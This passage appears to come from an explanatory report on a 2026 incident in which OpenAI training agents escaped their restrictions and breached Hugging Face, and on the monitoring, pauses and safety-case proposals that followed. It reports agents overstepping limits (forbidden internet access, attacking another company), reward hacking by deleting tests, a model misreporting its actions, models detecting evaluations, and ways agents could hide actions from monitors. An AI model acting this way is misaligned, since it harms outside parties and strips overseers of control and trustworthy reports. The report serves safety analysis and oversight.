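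Within that scope, the investigators had unusually good evidence. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning and estimate that these contain a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

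OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that the text mentions every important omission, and that they accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. One reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for independence. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

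### Missed warnings and a faster response

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. An internal team saw an agent use a message board in late May, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI already had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. A security alert finally led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

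OpenAI later replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is similar to a score on development data, because OpenAI had used its findings about the incident to improve its monitors.

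An incident in September is a better test. During a training run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and sent queries to a public chatbot. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is a great improvement on July, but it is only one case, and such a report would not include an escape that the monitors missed.

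The remaining gaps are also hard for outsiders to judge. In October, METR and Redwood reported on an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times says they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

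### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused work in August and again after the September incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports the August pause and mentions a second reason for it, early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. Anthropic described its own measures in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

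| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

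OpenAI used the pauses to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

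OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model in the September incident. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. The decision shows that a newer version can be less safe than the one before it, and that a developer's own tests can detect this.

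### Safety cases before training

Safety reviews used to focus on models close to release, but the July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

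The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and penalise attempts to hack the environment. They should use versions of the model in training to attack their own isolated environments, and store transcripts where no agent can alter them. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically. These guidelines correspond closely to what went wrong in July, and cover only reinforcement learning, not later use.

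Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports OpenAI figures for six models. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of the examined sessions in which people were using OpenAI's coding agent. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of how the models behave in real use.

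A safety case is the developer's own argument, so somebody else has to check it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support before it continues: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. OpenAI says training had reinforced cheating in the model behind the July attack, so a claim like the first, but about reward hacking, would have failed.

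In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other outside assessors. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the team's reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

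### Why graders should not see the reasoning

OpenAI wants monitors to read a model's written reasoning, but it does not want the automated graders in reinforcement learning to see it, because training changes the model based on the graders' scores.

Suppose an agent writes "I can't fix this, so I'll delete the test" and then deletes it. If a grader deducts points for that sentence, training can raise the score by making either the cheating or only the sentence less likely. In the second case, the agent still deletes tests, but the monitor no longer has its best evidence. The self-judging model in Zhou's experiment changed in a similar way.

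Developers have found it difficult to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning during training. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened accidentally with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misconduct), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several Claude models.

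Even without such mistakes, written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. Both abilities could make written reasoning less useful to monitors. Models that predict text better were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. Self-training often uses both methods, so a loop that improves a model may also make it harder to monitor. The researchers call their two measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

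Showing a monitor an agent's reasoning does not always help it catch violations. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain why the monitor missed more with the reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified, much as the investigators' own agents had adopted the attackers' point of view. Both models also came from the same family and may overlook the same problems.

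### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The companies' general safety frameworks treat faster AI research as a separate danger. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

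The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. The signs would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of model improvement completed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. By the earlier speed-up formula, a fivefold gain requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work. OpenAI has committed to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

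OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its approach is still based on this framework. Axios reported in August that the company intended to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so the thresholds may change.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Its threshold for AI research, the sustained doubling of pace described earlier, is lower than OpenAI's Critical level. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

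Both companies' thresholds concern how much AI speeds up research. The July incident showed that an agent well below those thresholds can still attack another company's systems, so a safety case for training has to cover such attacks too.

### The dispute over pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title recalls the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what others did. One investigator of the July attack argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning and might be the last.

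Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days after Amodei's essay that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can stop when its own model is not ready, and companies whose models are ready need not wait. OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release give this argument some support.

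But the pauses lasted only weeks, so they show that a company can tolerate a short delay but not that it would accept one long enough for a rival to overtake it. Anthropic's revised policy explicitly makes the company's willingness to stop depend on its lead. The strongest reason for coordination is that a company could then slow down without losing its position. However, shared rules could also delay useful models whose developers already have adequate safeguards.

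thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a 1 December post in which OpenAI called for common thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not yet said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
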